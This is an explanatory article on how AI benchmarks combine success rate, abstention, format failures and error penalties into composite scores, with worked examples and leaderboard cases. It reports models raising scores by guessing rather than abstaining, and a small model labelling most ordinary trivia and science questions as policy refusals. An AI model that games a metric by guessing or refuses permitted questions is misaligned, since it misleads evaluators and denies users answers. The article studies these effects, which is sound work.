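# Composite scores in AI evaluation: success rate, format failures, abstention and the F-beta score

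## What a composite score combines, and why evaluations use one

A composite score combines several measures of a model's behaviour into one number so that evaluators can rank models by it. The models are mostly large language models, which generate text in reply to a prompt. Evaluators typically run them on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers, and report a success rate, which is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of items, including any the model did not attempt. They often also record secondary measures that help explain the success rate, such as how often a model declines to answer or breaks the required output format. A leaderboard, which is a public ranking of models, can list these measures beside the success rate or combine them all into a composite score. Different formulas applied to the same results can put different models first.

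### The four outcomes of an item

On each item in a question-answering benchmark, a model answers correctly, answers wrongly, abstains, or produces a format failure. An abstention is a response that declines to answer because of uncertainty. A format failure is an output that the grader cannot read as an answer because it breaks the required form. For example, a model may reach its length limit before it fills in the answer field.

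The borders between these outcomes depend on the grader. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Their language-model grader marks a reply "not attempted" if the reply neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. This label covers both "I don't know" and advice to look the answer up online. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared two scores for one model, a version of OLMo 3. One relied on a grader's judgement of the whole reply, the other on a search for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. The scores differed by 0.309, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1, and the rule for spotting abstentions accounted for 0.273 of that difference.

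Format failures can also be counted as abstentions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of function calling, in which a model should sometimes call a piece of software and sometimes refrain. One model wrote its calls in its own format, and the standard parser, the program that reads the outputs, found a valid format in only 20.5% of cases. The parser treated the absence of a readable call as a correct decision to refrain, so the model's abstention accuracy was 97.5%, higher than that of any model whose outputs it could read properly. The paper therefore excluded the model from its comparison.

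Abstention also differs from policy refusal, where a model declines because a rule forbids the content, but the literature uses the two terms inconsistently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusals over potential harm. *RefusalBench* (2025) distinguishes "compliance refusal", which follows a safety policy, from "epistemic refusal", which responds to unreliable information. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) argues that safety refusals belong in safety benchmarks and would confound a score meant to measure capability.

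*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the narrower usage. In its benchmark, models label each output as an answer, an abstention or a policy refusal, and a parser puts outputs it cannot read in a separate category. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose the refusal label on 67% of items, although the questions covered subjects such as trivia, medicine and science. The model may have been following a policy or picking the wrong label, but in either case it would have looked extremely cautious if the benchmark had merged refusals with abstentions.

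### Rates and their denominators

The success rate is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of items. Attempted accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items the model answered, correctly or not. Wei and colleagues call these "overall correct" and "correct given attempted". The abstention rate and the format failure rate are also fractions of all items. Many papers call the fraction of all items answered "coverage", and the success rate equals coverage multiplied by attempted accuracy.

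Three invented models, each tested on the same 1,000 items, show how far the rates can diverge.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Format failures | Coverage | Success rate | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 480 | 0 | 20 | 98.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| B | 400 | 100 | 490 | 10 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| C | 450 | 250 | 50 | 250 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 64.3% |

Success rate ranks the models A, C, B, and attempted accuracy ranks them in the reverse order. Model A answers nearly everything and is wrong almost as often as it is right. Model B abstains on about half the items and is usually right on the rest. Model C's output is incorrectly formatted on a quarter of its items, and the counts don't show how many of those outputs contained a correct answer.

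Metrics with the same name can have different denominators, and authors do not always make clear which one they use. "Hallucination rate" has at least three meanings. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) divides wrong answers by all items, which gives model A a rate of 48.0%. Meng and colleagues divide wrong answers by answered items, which gives 49.0%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all items the model did not get right, including abstentions, which gives 96.0%. Model B's rates, in the same order, are 10.0%, 20.0% and 16.7%.

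The term "accuracy" is also ambiguous. Ravikumar compares a model with 0.85 accuracy and 5% abstention to another with 0.85 accuracy and 40% abstention. Accuracy here must mean attempted accuracy, because a model that abstains on 40% of items cannot be right on more than 60% of them.

### Why evaluators want one number

The simplest reason to use a composite score is that readers will rank the models anyway. Ravikumar notes that reporting three numbers does not produce a ranking, "and practitioners rank". Without a rule from the evaluator, readers will choose their own, perhaps by sorting on the first column. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) concede in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that analysing their four factuality tasks separately gives the most complete insight, but in their main table they rank models by average accuracy across the four because that makes comparison easier. Wei and colleagues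 likewise call a single number useful even if imperfect.

Evaluations also use composite scores because a plain success rate rewards guessing. A wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues showed this effect by running SimpleQA on two OpenAI models. o4-mini got 20.6% of items right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini had the higher success rate even though it made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often, not from greater knowledge.

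Jackson and colleagues give the same reason for their Omniscience Index, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, divides by all items and multiplies by 100. When they published it in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest success rate, 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had a success rate of 36% but led the index at 4.8 because it gave fewer wrong answers.

This is an argument only against ranking by success rate alone, since reporting the error rate alongside it would expose the guessing just as well. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers select and tune models by headline figures, so a separate measure of errors changes little while the headline figure still rewards guesses. They reviewed ten widely used evaluations and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Their reply seems right where developers do optimize for the headline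 figure, but it is less relevant to a reader who only wants to know how two finished models behave.

A choice of measure carries little weight if it is made after the results are in, because several defensible measures can each rank a different model first. An evaluation that yields half a dozen rates gives developers half a dozen chances to find one that favors their model. The developer of model A could report success rate, and the developer of model B could report attempted accuracy. The developer of model C could deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, which puts C first with 387.5 points, ahead of A with 380 and B with 375.

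Fixing the rule in advance removes that freedom. Meng and colleagues named one primary score and, before scoring the test items, recorded cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal later changes) of the data, prompts and grading code. Moon did much the same with hypotheses and statistical tests and logged every later change, but acknowledged that the record is self-attested and not a public preregistration.

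But the protection comes from committing to a score in advance, and an evaluator can commit to a plain success rate just as firmly. A composite also requires someone to choose weights. Meng and colleagues check whether their ranking depends on the abstention weight by recomputing the score with a correct abstention worth 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times a correct answer.

### A primary measure with diagnostics beside it

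The main alternative to a composite score is to rank by one simple measure and report the diagnostics in the same table. Wen and colleagues lean toward this approach. They write that "no single metric captures all aspects of performance" and recommend reporting task performance, abstention performance and coverage together, along with measures of the trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

The image-question task in Cheng and colleagues' suite shows the benefit of reporting diagnostics alongside accuracy. An answer counts as accurate only if it includes the essential facts and contradicts nothing known to be true. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.9% and GPT-5 scored 44.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. But the diagnostics show that Gemini 2.5 Pro included the essential facts more often (67.7% against 59.9%), while GPT-5 more often avoided contradictions (64.7% against 58.8%). A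 user more concerned about omissions would therefore choose Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one more concerned about false statements would choose GPT-5, but neither could make that choice from the accuracy scores alone.

Diagnostics matter just as much when the primary measure already rewards abstention. The primary score in *Know2Guess* is the share of test questions that a model handled correctly, either by giving the right answer to one of the 867 answerable questions or by abstaining on one of the 213 that have no supported answer. Qwen3-8B scored 0.472. It abstained on all 213 questions without a supported answer, but the separate measure of needless abstentions shows that it also declined 36% of the answerable ones.

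An evaluator can also report a composite score alongside separate rates. Jackson and colleagues rank by their index but also report success rate and hallucination rate. The evaluator still has to decide which figure to rank by, and how that figure should change when one kind of outcome replaces another.

### Ways of combining, and the trade-off rate

Composite scores come in a handful of forms:

- A weighted sum multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results.
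- A fixed penalty deducts a set number of points for each unwanted outcome, as the Omniscience Index does for wrong answers.
- An F-beta score is the weighted harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned results that are right) and recall (the share of the results sought that the system found), with beta setting the weight on recall.
- A product multiplies the measures together, as Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, does to decide how much each benchmark should count, so that a poor value on any one factor heavily discounts the whole.
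- A logarithmic score adds up the logarithms of the measures and needs a floor, a small positive value in place of zero, because zero has no logarithm.

The trade-off rate makes these forms comparable. It is the amount of one measure that a model can lose, in return for a small gain in another, without any change in its score. For a score S that rises with two measures x and y, the loss in y that cancels a small gain in x is

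(∂S/∂x) ÷ (∂S/∂y)

per unit of x. Suppose S is 0.9 times the success rate plus 0.1 times the share of outputs in the correct format. One percentage point more of well-formed outputs adds 0.1 points to the score, and a fall of 0.11 points in the success rate takes it away again. The trade-off rate is 0.11 for every model. If S is instead the product of the same two measures, the rate depends on where a model stands. It is 0.51 for model A and 0.60 for model C.

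The measures seldom change independently, though the calculation treats them as if they could. When a format failure is fixed, the response becomes a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, so better formatting usually also raises the success rate.

### Two meanings of "abstention penalty"

The phrase "abstention penalty" can describe two opposite rules. Some scores penalize abstention. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports a "False Abstention Cost", which measures how often a model declines questions that it has answered correctly under favourable conditions. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) averages the share of unanswerable questions that the model rightly declined with one minus the share of answerable questions it wrongly declined, and calls the result honesty. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) scores every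 abstention as incorrect.

Other scores penalise errors and so favour abstention. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, deducts four points for a wrong answer and none for an abstention.

The two readings can produce opposite rankings. With a deduction of one point per abstention, model A leads with 500 points, followed by C with 400 and B with −90. With a deduction of one point per wrong answer, B leads with 300, followed by C with 200 and A with 20. The confusion arises partly because a deduction for errors gives a model the same incentives as a credit for abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues show. The term "error penalty", written L, avoids the ambiguity. It is the number of points deducted for a wrong answer when a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0.

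## Weighted sums and the weights that take effect

With three measures, a weighted sum takes the form

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where the weights are usually positive and add up to 1. A higher value of each measure has to count as better, so an evaluator who wants to penalize abstention enters the share of items on which the model did not abstain. The trade-off rate between two measures is the ratio of their weights, which is why it is the same for every model.

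Suppose an evaluator weights the success rate at 0.6, the share of outputs in a valid format at 0.2 and the share of outputs that are not abstentions at 0.2. The three invented models then score as follows.

| Model | 0.6 × success rate | 0.2 × valid format | 0.2 × not abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.196 | 0.200 | 0.696 |
| B | 0.240 | 0.198 | 0.102 | 0.540 |
| C | 0.270 | 0.150 | 0.190 | 0.610 |
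| Highest minus lowest | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.098 | 0.156 |

At these weights, abstaining on one percentage point fewer items offsets a drop of a third of a point in the success rate. Model B's 490 abstentions lower its score by 0.098, as much as a 16-point drop in success rate would. If B replaced all of them with wrong answers, its score would rise to 0.638 and it would overtake C without answering any more items correctly. If instead all 500 of B's answers had been right, it would have matched A's success rate of 50% with no wrong answers, but its score would have been 0.600, still the lowest of the three.

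Composite scores have a longer history outside AI, where governments and newspapers use them to rank countries and universities. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a handbook on how to build them (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2008). Specialists call a weighted sum compensatory, because a large enough advantage on one measure can offset any disadvantage on another. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, note that critics object to linear rules for this reason, though most existing indices use them.

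A weighted sum lets a high score on one measure compensate for a low score on another, which is a defect when a measure is really a requirement. If another program has to read the model's output, accuracy elsewhere doesn't make up for an answer the program can't read. Where the evaluator would accept a trade between measures, a weighted sum expresses it exactly, but the weights have to be chosen as exchange rates. The weight on abstention, for example, has to reflect how much success rate the evaluator would give up to avoid one more abstention. A general judgment of how important abstention is can't settle the weight, because a measure's influence on the ranking also depends on the models being compared.

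### Stated weight and effective weight

In the worked example, the success rate has three times the weight of the share not abstained, but it affects the scores less. The models' success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points, which changes the score by 0.06, while their shares not abstained differ by up to 49 points, which changes it by 0.098. A measure on which all the models were equal would not affect the ranking at any weight.

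One way to measure this is the effective weight, which Paruolo and colleagues trace to work by Stanley and Wang in 1968. It is the covariance between a measure's weighted contribution and the total score, divided by the variance of the total score. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The effective weights always add up to 1. For models A, B and C, they are 0.38 for the success rate, 0.01 for valid format and 0.61 for the share not abstained, compared with the evaluator's stated weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

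An effective weight describes the whole group of models and can mislead about a particular pair. Format has almost no effective weight here because the model with the worst formatting, C, ranks in the middle. Yet format accounts for 0.046 of A's 0.086 lead over C, more than half. Effective weights can also be negative, so they are awkward to interpret as shares.

Paruolo and colleagues therefore prefer the "main effect", which is the fraction by which the variance of the index would fall, on average, if one component could be held constant. They illustrate it with a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated, the main effect of publications is 0.78 and that of each of the others is 0.016. Publications therefore largely determine the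 ranking, although the dean meant the three to count equally.

The same thing happens in published rankings. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 0.20 and recruiters' opinion had a weight of 0.10. But recruiters' opinion had more than twice the influence, with a main effect of 0.45 on a linear fit, compared with 0.19 for the ratio.

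An evaluator cannot always find sensible weights that give each component its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues show that, for linear relationships, exactly one set of weights does so, but some of those weights may be negative. A negative weight would deduct points for a better result. They found this problem in most of the indices they examined, because of the correlations between components.

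### Rescaling

How much a measure counts in a weighted sum depends on its scale as well as its assigned weight. If an evaluator records the success rate as a percentage and the other measures as fractions, the success rate counts a hundred times as much as it would with the same assigned weight on the fractional scale.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition affected by a mistake of this kind. Teams built agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, to handle industrial equipment maintenance. The competition had two tracks, planning and execution. Each track's score gave a weight of 0.6 to results on the scenarios behind the public leaderboard, 0.3 to results on hidden scenarios and 0.1 to a semantic measure called t-match. The first two ran from 0 to 100,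 but t-match ran from 0 to 1, so it never added more than 0.05 points to a track score and its stated weight of 10% had practically no effect. Putting t-match on the same scale as the other two would have swapped first place with second and third with fourth.

Putting every measure on a scale from 0 to 1 prevents that error but does not give the measures equal influence, as the worked example shows. A common further step is min-max rescaling, which sets the lowest model on each measure to 0 and the highest to 1. The contributions of the three measures then span exactly 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The scores become 0.992 for A, 0.200 for B and 0.480 for C. The order stays the same, but one more percentage point of items not abstained now offsets only 0.07 points of success rate, down from 0.33.

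Min-max rescaling also makes the exchange rate depend on which models are compared. Suppose we add a fourth model that has a success rate of 10% and falls between the others on the remaining measures. The range of success rates grows from 10 points to 40, and the 0.07 becomes 0.27, although the weights and the first three models haven't changed. Dividing each measure by its standard deviation, the other usual method, has the same drawback.

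Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the scale to something outside the group. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) tests agents by having them run a simulated online clothing shop. It measures growth in the shop's net assets on a scale where zero is the result of a scripted policy that attends but never acts, and the top is the result of the best scripted policy. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the old models' scores. The choice of reference still affects how much this term influences the composite score. If the best script had earned twice as much above the zero point, the models' scores on this term and the differences between them would be roughly half as large.

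### Overlapping measures

Rescaling the components does not change the correlations between them. In a second version of the dean's example, Paruolo and colleagues give all three components the same variance but let teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The main effect is then 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two. Two components that largely measure the same thing act as one component with double the weight.

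Overlap is hard to avoid when a composite score combines a success rate with diagnostics, because a correct answer is by definition readable and not an abstention. In the worked example, turning a wrong answer into a correct one raises only the success rate. Turning a format failure into a correct answer raises both the success rate and the format measure, so it adds 0.8 of a point per item, even though the stated weight on success is 0.6.

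Sometimes a composite score counts the same measure twice under different names. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) studies two programs that automatically improve a model's instructions: GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, and SkillOpt, which edits a separate document of advice. Its composite gives a weight of 0.45 to answer quality, 0.20 to format compliance, 0.20 to correctness and 0.15 to whether the call to the model succeeded. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, quality means word overlap with the reference answer and correctness means an exact match. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, both mean an exact match, so exact match has a combined weight of 0.65. The paper states this and describes it as intentional.

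The composite also understates the gain in correctness. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, GEPA's prompt raised the share of exact matches on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%, a gain of 5.6 points, but the composite rose by only 4.36 points. Correctness contributed 3.64 of those points, and better formatting and more successful calls contributed the other 0.72. A reader who saw only the composite could not tell how much of the gain came from correctness. Giummarra and colleagues guard against this by treating each benchmark's own measure as primary and the composite as a supplement. They also fixed the weights before the test runs.

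### Testing a ranking against other weights

Since any set of weights is partly arbitrary, some evaluators recompute their rankings with other weights. How much the rankings change depends heavily on how closely the components agree.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues weight the shop's financial result at 0.7, reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) at 0.2 and continuity (the share of working periods the agent attended) at 0.1. They compared seven models on 11 tasks under these weights, under weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and on the financial result alone. The ranking changed only when reliability had the higher weight, where Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped fifth and sixth place.

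The component scores explain this stability. Every model scored 1.000 on continuity, so that term added 0.1 to every total and did not affect the ranking. The other two components put only one pair of models in opposite orders. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better financially, and GPT-5.6 Sol was more reliable. In every other pair, one model scored higher on both components, so no positive weights could reverse their order. The test confirms that the ranking is robust, but almost any choice of weights would have given much the same result.

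The test leaves out a more fragile comparison, between human experts and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Working with the same tools, the humans averaged 0.708 and the model 0.700. The humans were more reliable (0.944 against 0.852) but made slightly less money (0.599 against 0.614 on the financial scale). If the weight on continuity stays at 0.1, the model moves ahead once the weight on reliability falls below about 0.13. Some of the human results also came from second attempts, and counting only the earliest completed attempt at each task lowers the human average to 0.656, below the model's.

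The continuity term had an effect in a separate experiment, in which Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on five other tasks. The model's continuity rose from 0.521 to 0.741. With the same weight of 0.1 that had no effect among the leading models, this rise contributed 0.022 to the trained model's gain of 0.237.

Agreement between components also limits what the worked example can show. Model A beats C on all three measures and loses to B only on format, by one percentage point. A comes first unless the format measure has more than ten times the weight of the success rate, so its lead would look very robust in a sensitivity test. But A leads because the evaluator chose to count abstention against a model and left out errors. If attempted accuracy replaces the share not abstained, at the same weights, the scores are 0.598 for A, 0.598 for B and 0.549 for C. A's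 lead nearly disappears, which varying the weights alone would not reveal.

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how a rule about missing data can matter more than the weights. The benchmark ran four models through ten psychology experiments in a web browser, with ten sessions per model for each experiment. The composite score gives a weight of 0.15 to completion, 0.35 to accuracy and 0.50 to "signatures", the patterns that people reliably show in each experiment. Averaged over all sessions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.6, Kimi K2.5 44.2, GPT-5.4 nano 36.1 and a Qwen3 model 26.4. The order was the same under three alternative weightings, including one that counted only signatures.

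Many sessions ended too early to test for signatures, however, so Fernandez and colleagues also averaged over only the sessions in which at least half of the signature weight could be tested. Qwen3's score then rose 22 points to 48.3, which moved it from fourth place to third, and it came second under the signatures-only weighting. The rise was this large because the components overlap. A session abandoned at the start loses points for completion, and it also loses the signature points because a session with no testable signature gets a zero for them. A script that pressed random keys always finished and averaged 31.3, more than Qwen3's average over all sessions. Neither average is clearly right, because averaging over all sessions mixes failure to finish with failure to behave like a person, while leaving out the short sessions compares models on different material, since Qwen3 had no usable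 session on three of the ten experiments.

Adding a component can change a ranking more than reweighting the existing ones can. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SOOHAK*, tested eleven models on two sets of mathematics problems, one easier and one at research level, and on a "refusal" set of 99 flawed problems. A model passes a flawed problem by pointing out the flaw, which is neither a policy refusal nor an admission of uncertainty. The scores count an item as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 62.4 to 61.2 on the simple average of the two ordinary sets, but GPT-5 led by 61.3 to 58.4 when the refusal set was included with equal weight.

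GLM-5 gained most from the change. Recomputing the averages from the published rates moves it from eighth place to third, although the paper reports a rise of three places. The three sets have equal weights, but their scores vary by very different amounts. Scores on the refusal set range from 5% to 74%, which can move the average by 23 points, while the easier and harder sets can move it by 10 and 11 points. The refusal set is also small, so each of its items counts about seven times as much as an item in the 702-item easier set.

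Whether the top-ranked model changes also depends on how success is measured. Son and colleagues report the average success rate over the three attempts as well. With those rates in the same three-part average, Gemini 3 Pro stays ahead of GPT-5, by 47.8 to 47.2.

The winner of the industrial maintenance competition depended on the weights. The final score gave 0.4 to planning and 0.6 to execution, and Smart Maintenance Crew beat WaterLevel by 57.002 to 56.775. With equal weights, WaterLevel would have won by 0.398. The two teams tie when execution has a weight of about 0.56, so a small, defensible reduction in that weight would have changed the winner.

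Patel and colleagues recomputed the ranking for 80 combinations of track weight and t-match scale. The official winner came first in 44% of them. Kendall's tau between the recomputed and official rankings (1 if identical, −1 if reversed) averaged 0.61. The 44% figure probably makes the result look more arbitrary than it was, since the combinations include weights of 0 and 1, which drop a track altogether. A more basic problem is that the top two teams were nearly level. Each track had only 11 hidden scenarios, and solving one more in the execution track would have added 1.64 points to a team's final score, seven times the winning margin.

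All 80 combinations kept the same split in weight between public and hidden scenarios. Teams could tune their agents against the public leaderboard but not against the hidden scenarios, and in the execution track, public and hidden results were not significantly correlated (−0.13 across 13 teams). If hidden results had counted for 0.6 and public ones for 0.3, the official winner would have scored about 48.9, and BlueCube, officially fourth, about 52.9.

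## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

Under an error penalty of L, a model's average score is

S = (correct − L × wrong) ÷ all items

When L is 0, S is the success rate. The formula is a weighted sum with one weight, L, which determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a model's answer has a probability p of being right. Answering earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is p − L(1 − p). Abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore the better choice when

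p > L/(1 + L) = t

A penalty of L = t/(1 − t) sets a confidence threshold of t. A penalty of 1 therefore gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The four-point deduction in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* gives 80%. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a penalty of one third makes a blind guess score zero on average.

Chow (1970) derived the rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* for recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

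Giving credit for abstentions has the same effect as penalizing errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. If we add L to each score and divide by 1 + L, the scores become 1, t and 0, where t = L/(1 + L). Every item's score changes in the same way, so the ranking of models stays the same. Giving 75% credit for an abstention is therefore equivalent to deducting three points for an error. Kalai and colleagues prefer the version with credit because the incentive is easier to see: a model that can get 75% credit by abstaining should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a third version, with 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score for answering is then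 p − t.

### One threshold for any three rewards

The same rescaling works for any three rewards. Subtract the reward for a wrong answer from all three, then divide by the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. The result is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and, for an abstention,

t = (abstention reward − wrong reward) ÷ (correct reward − wrong reward)

An exam that gives 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer has a threshold t of 25%. Ravikumar points out that a sweep over t from 0 up to 1 covers every rule that gives more for a correct answer than for an abstention, and at least as much for an abstention as for a wrong answer. A rule that gives less for an abstention than for a wrong answer has a negative threshold, which is outside this range, and any answer scores higher than an abstention.

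If an evaluator re-scores one fixed set of answers at several thresholds and averages the results, the average is equivalent to the score at a single threshold, so it loses the information the sweep provided. The equivalent threshold depends on whether the scale deducts points for errors or gives credit for abstentions. For thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, the average with deductions is the score at the mean penalty, 3.25, which corresponds to a threshold of 76%. With credit for abstentions, it is the score at the mean threshold, 54%.

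### The three models under a penalty

Format failures are a fourth outcome, and varying t does not determine how to score them. Here they score 0, like abstentions. The table gives total points over 1,000 items.

| L | t | A | B | C | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 500 | 400 | 450 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 380 | 375 | 387.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −940 | 100 | −300 | 0 |
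| 9 | 90% | −3,820 | −500 | −1,800 | 0 |

Model A leads when L is below about 0.22, C leads between about 0.22 and 0.33, and B leads above that. Each crossing point depends on the accuracy of the extra answers that one model gives. A answers 280 more items than C but gets only 50 more right, a rate of 17.9%, so the extra answers raise A's score only if the threshold is below 17.9%. C answers 200 more items than B and gets 50 more right, so those two tie at a threshold of 25%.

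C's brief lead depends on how the evaluator scores its 250 format failures. If abstentions earn credit but format failures earn none, the failures count as wrong answers, and C would trail A at every penalty.

The score can also be written as

S = coverage × (attempted accuracy − t) ÷ (1 − t)

so a model scores above zero only if its attempted accuracy exceeds the threshold. A drops below zero at a threshold of 51.0%, C at 64.3% and B at 80%. Beyond that, a program that always abstains beats all three.

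### AA-Omniscience

The best-known score of this kind is the Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, which gives a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. A partially correct answer, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8, scores 0, the same as an abstention. In the prompt, Jackson and colleagues tell models that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but they do not state the penalty.

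At launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest success rates, but their hallucination rates (wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right) were 64% and 81%, so they answered about 39% and 49% of all questions incorrectly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but its success rate was only 16%, which implies an index of about −6.

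In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, moved to a new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, and drops those that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before. The company calls the index a "net score".

Jackson and colleagues reported that each of the three measures had a different leader at launch. This was also true on the leaderboard in their April 2026 results and at two later dates.

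| Date | Highest net score | Highest success rate | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| Early November 2026 (v1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

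The November leaders' rates of right and wrong answers can be calculated from the published figures. Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it must have been right on 68% of questions and wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11%, must have been right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. The two would tie at a penalty of roughly half a point per wrong answer, so Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but was not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

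### Models that rarely answer

The September leader on hallucination rate, MiniCPM5-1B, has only one billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reported that it declined the vast majority of questions and had an index of −1, while other models under two billion parameters scored between −70 and −89. That index and its 1% hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard together imply that it got at most about 1% of the questions right.

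Artificial Analysis called abstaining the more honest posture, and it is better than inventing answers. But a low hallucination rate does not show that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't, since a model that never answers has a perfect rate of 0%.

Ranking first on net score this way is harder, but abstaining can still make up for a large gap in knowledge. MiniCPM5-2B, a slightly larger model from the same developer, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), for a net score of −12. Qwen3.5 9B got 16% right but scored −53. MiniCPM5-2B scores higher at any penalty above about 0.16 per wrong answer, because Qwen3.5 9B's extra answers were mostly wrong.

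A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that no real model came close to always abstaining, since the lowest attempt rate was 42%. Always abstaining also beat all eight models when Ravikumar re-scored the 2024 SimpleQA results with penalties of 1 and 2.

Ravikumar argues that when a model ranks first by always abstaining, the result is correct as a decision but useless as a measure of capability. This seems right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as the penalty implies, a user is better off not using a model that scores below zero. But ranking first by abstaining is not evidence that a model knows more than the others. Ravikumar proposes publishing scores across the whole sweep of thresholds, to show the threshold at which each model stops being worth consulting.

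Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an overall ranking based on nine evaluations, uses two separate rates from AA-Omniscience instead of the net score. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the success rate a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that always abstained would therefore get 5 of the 15 available points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

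This combination can even penalize a correct answer. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its success rate would rise from 68% to 69%, adding 0.10 points to the index. Its wrong answers would still be 22% of all questions, but they would now make up 71% of the questions it did not get right, up from 69%. That would subtract about 0.11 points, so the index would fall slightly. The net score would rise by one point.

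### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues base their case for changing the main benchmarks on their survey of ten evaluations from four leaderboards: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Only WildBench, where language models grade chat replies on a scale of 1 to 10, gives any credit for uncertainty. But its instructions could lead a grader to give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, and to give a fair reply that contains a hallucination a 5 or 6.

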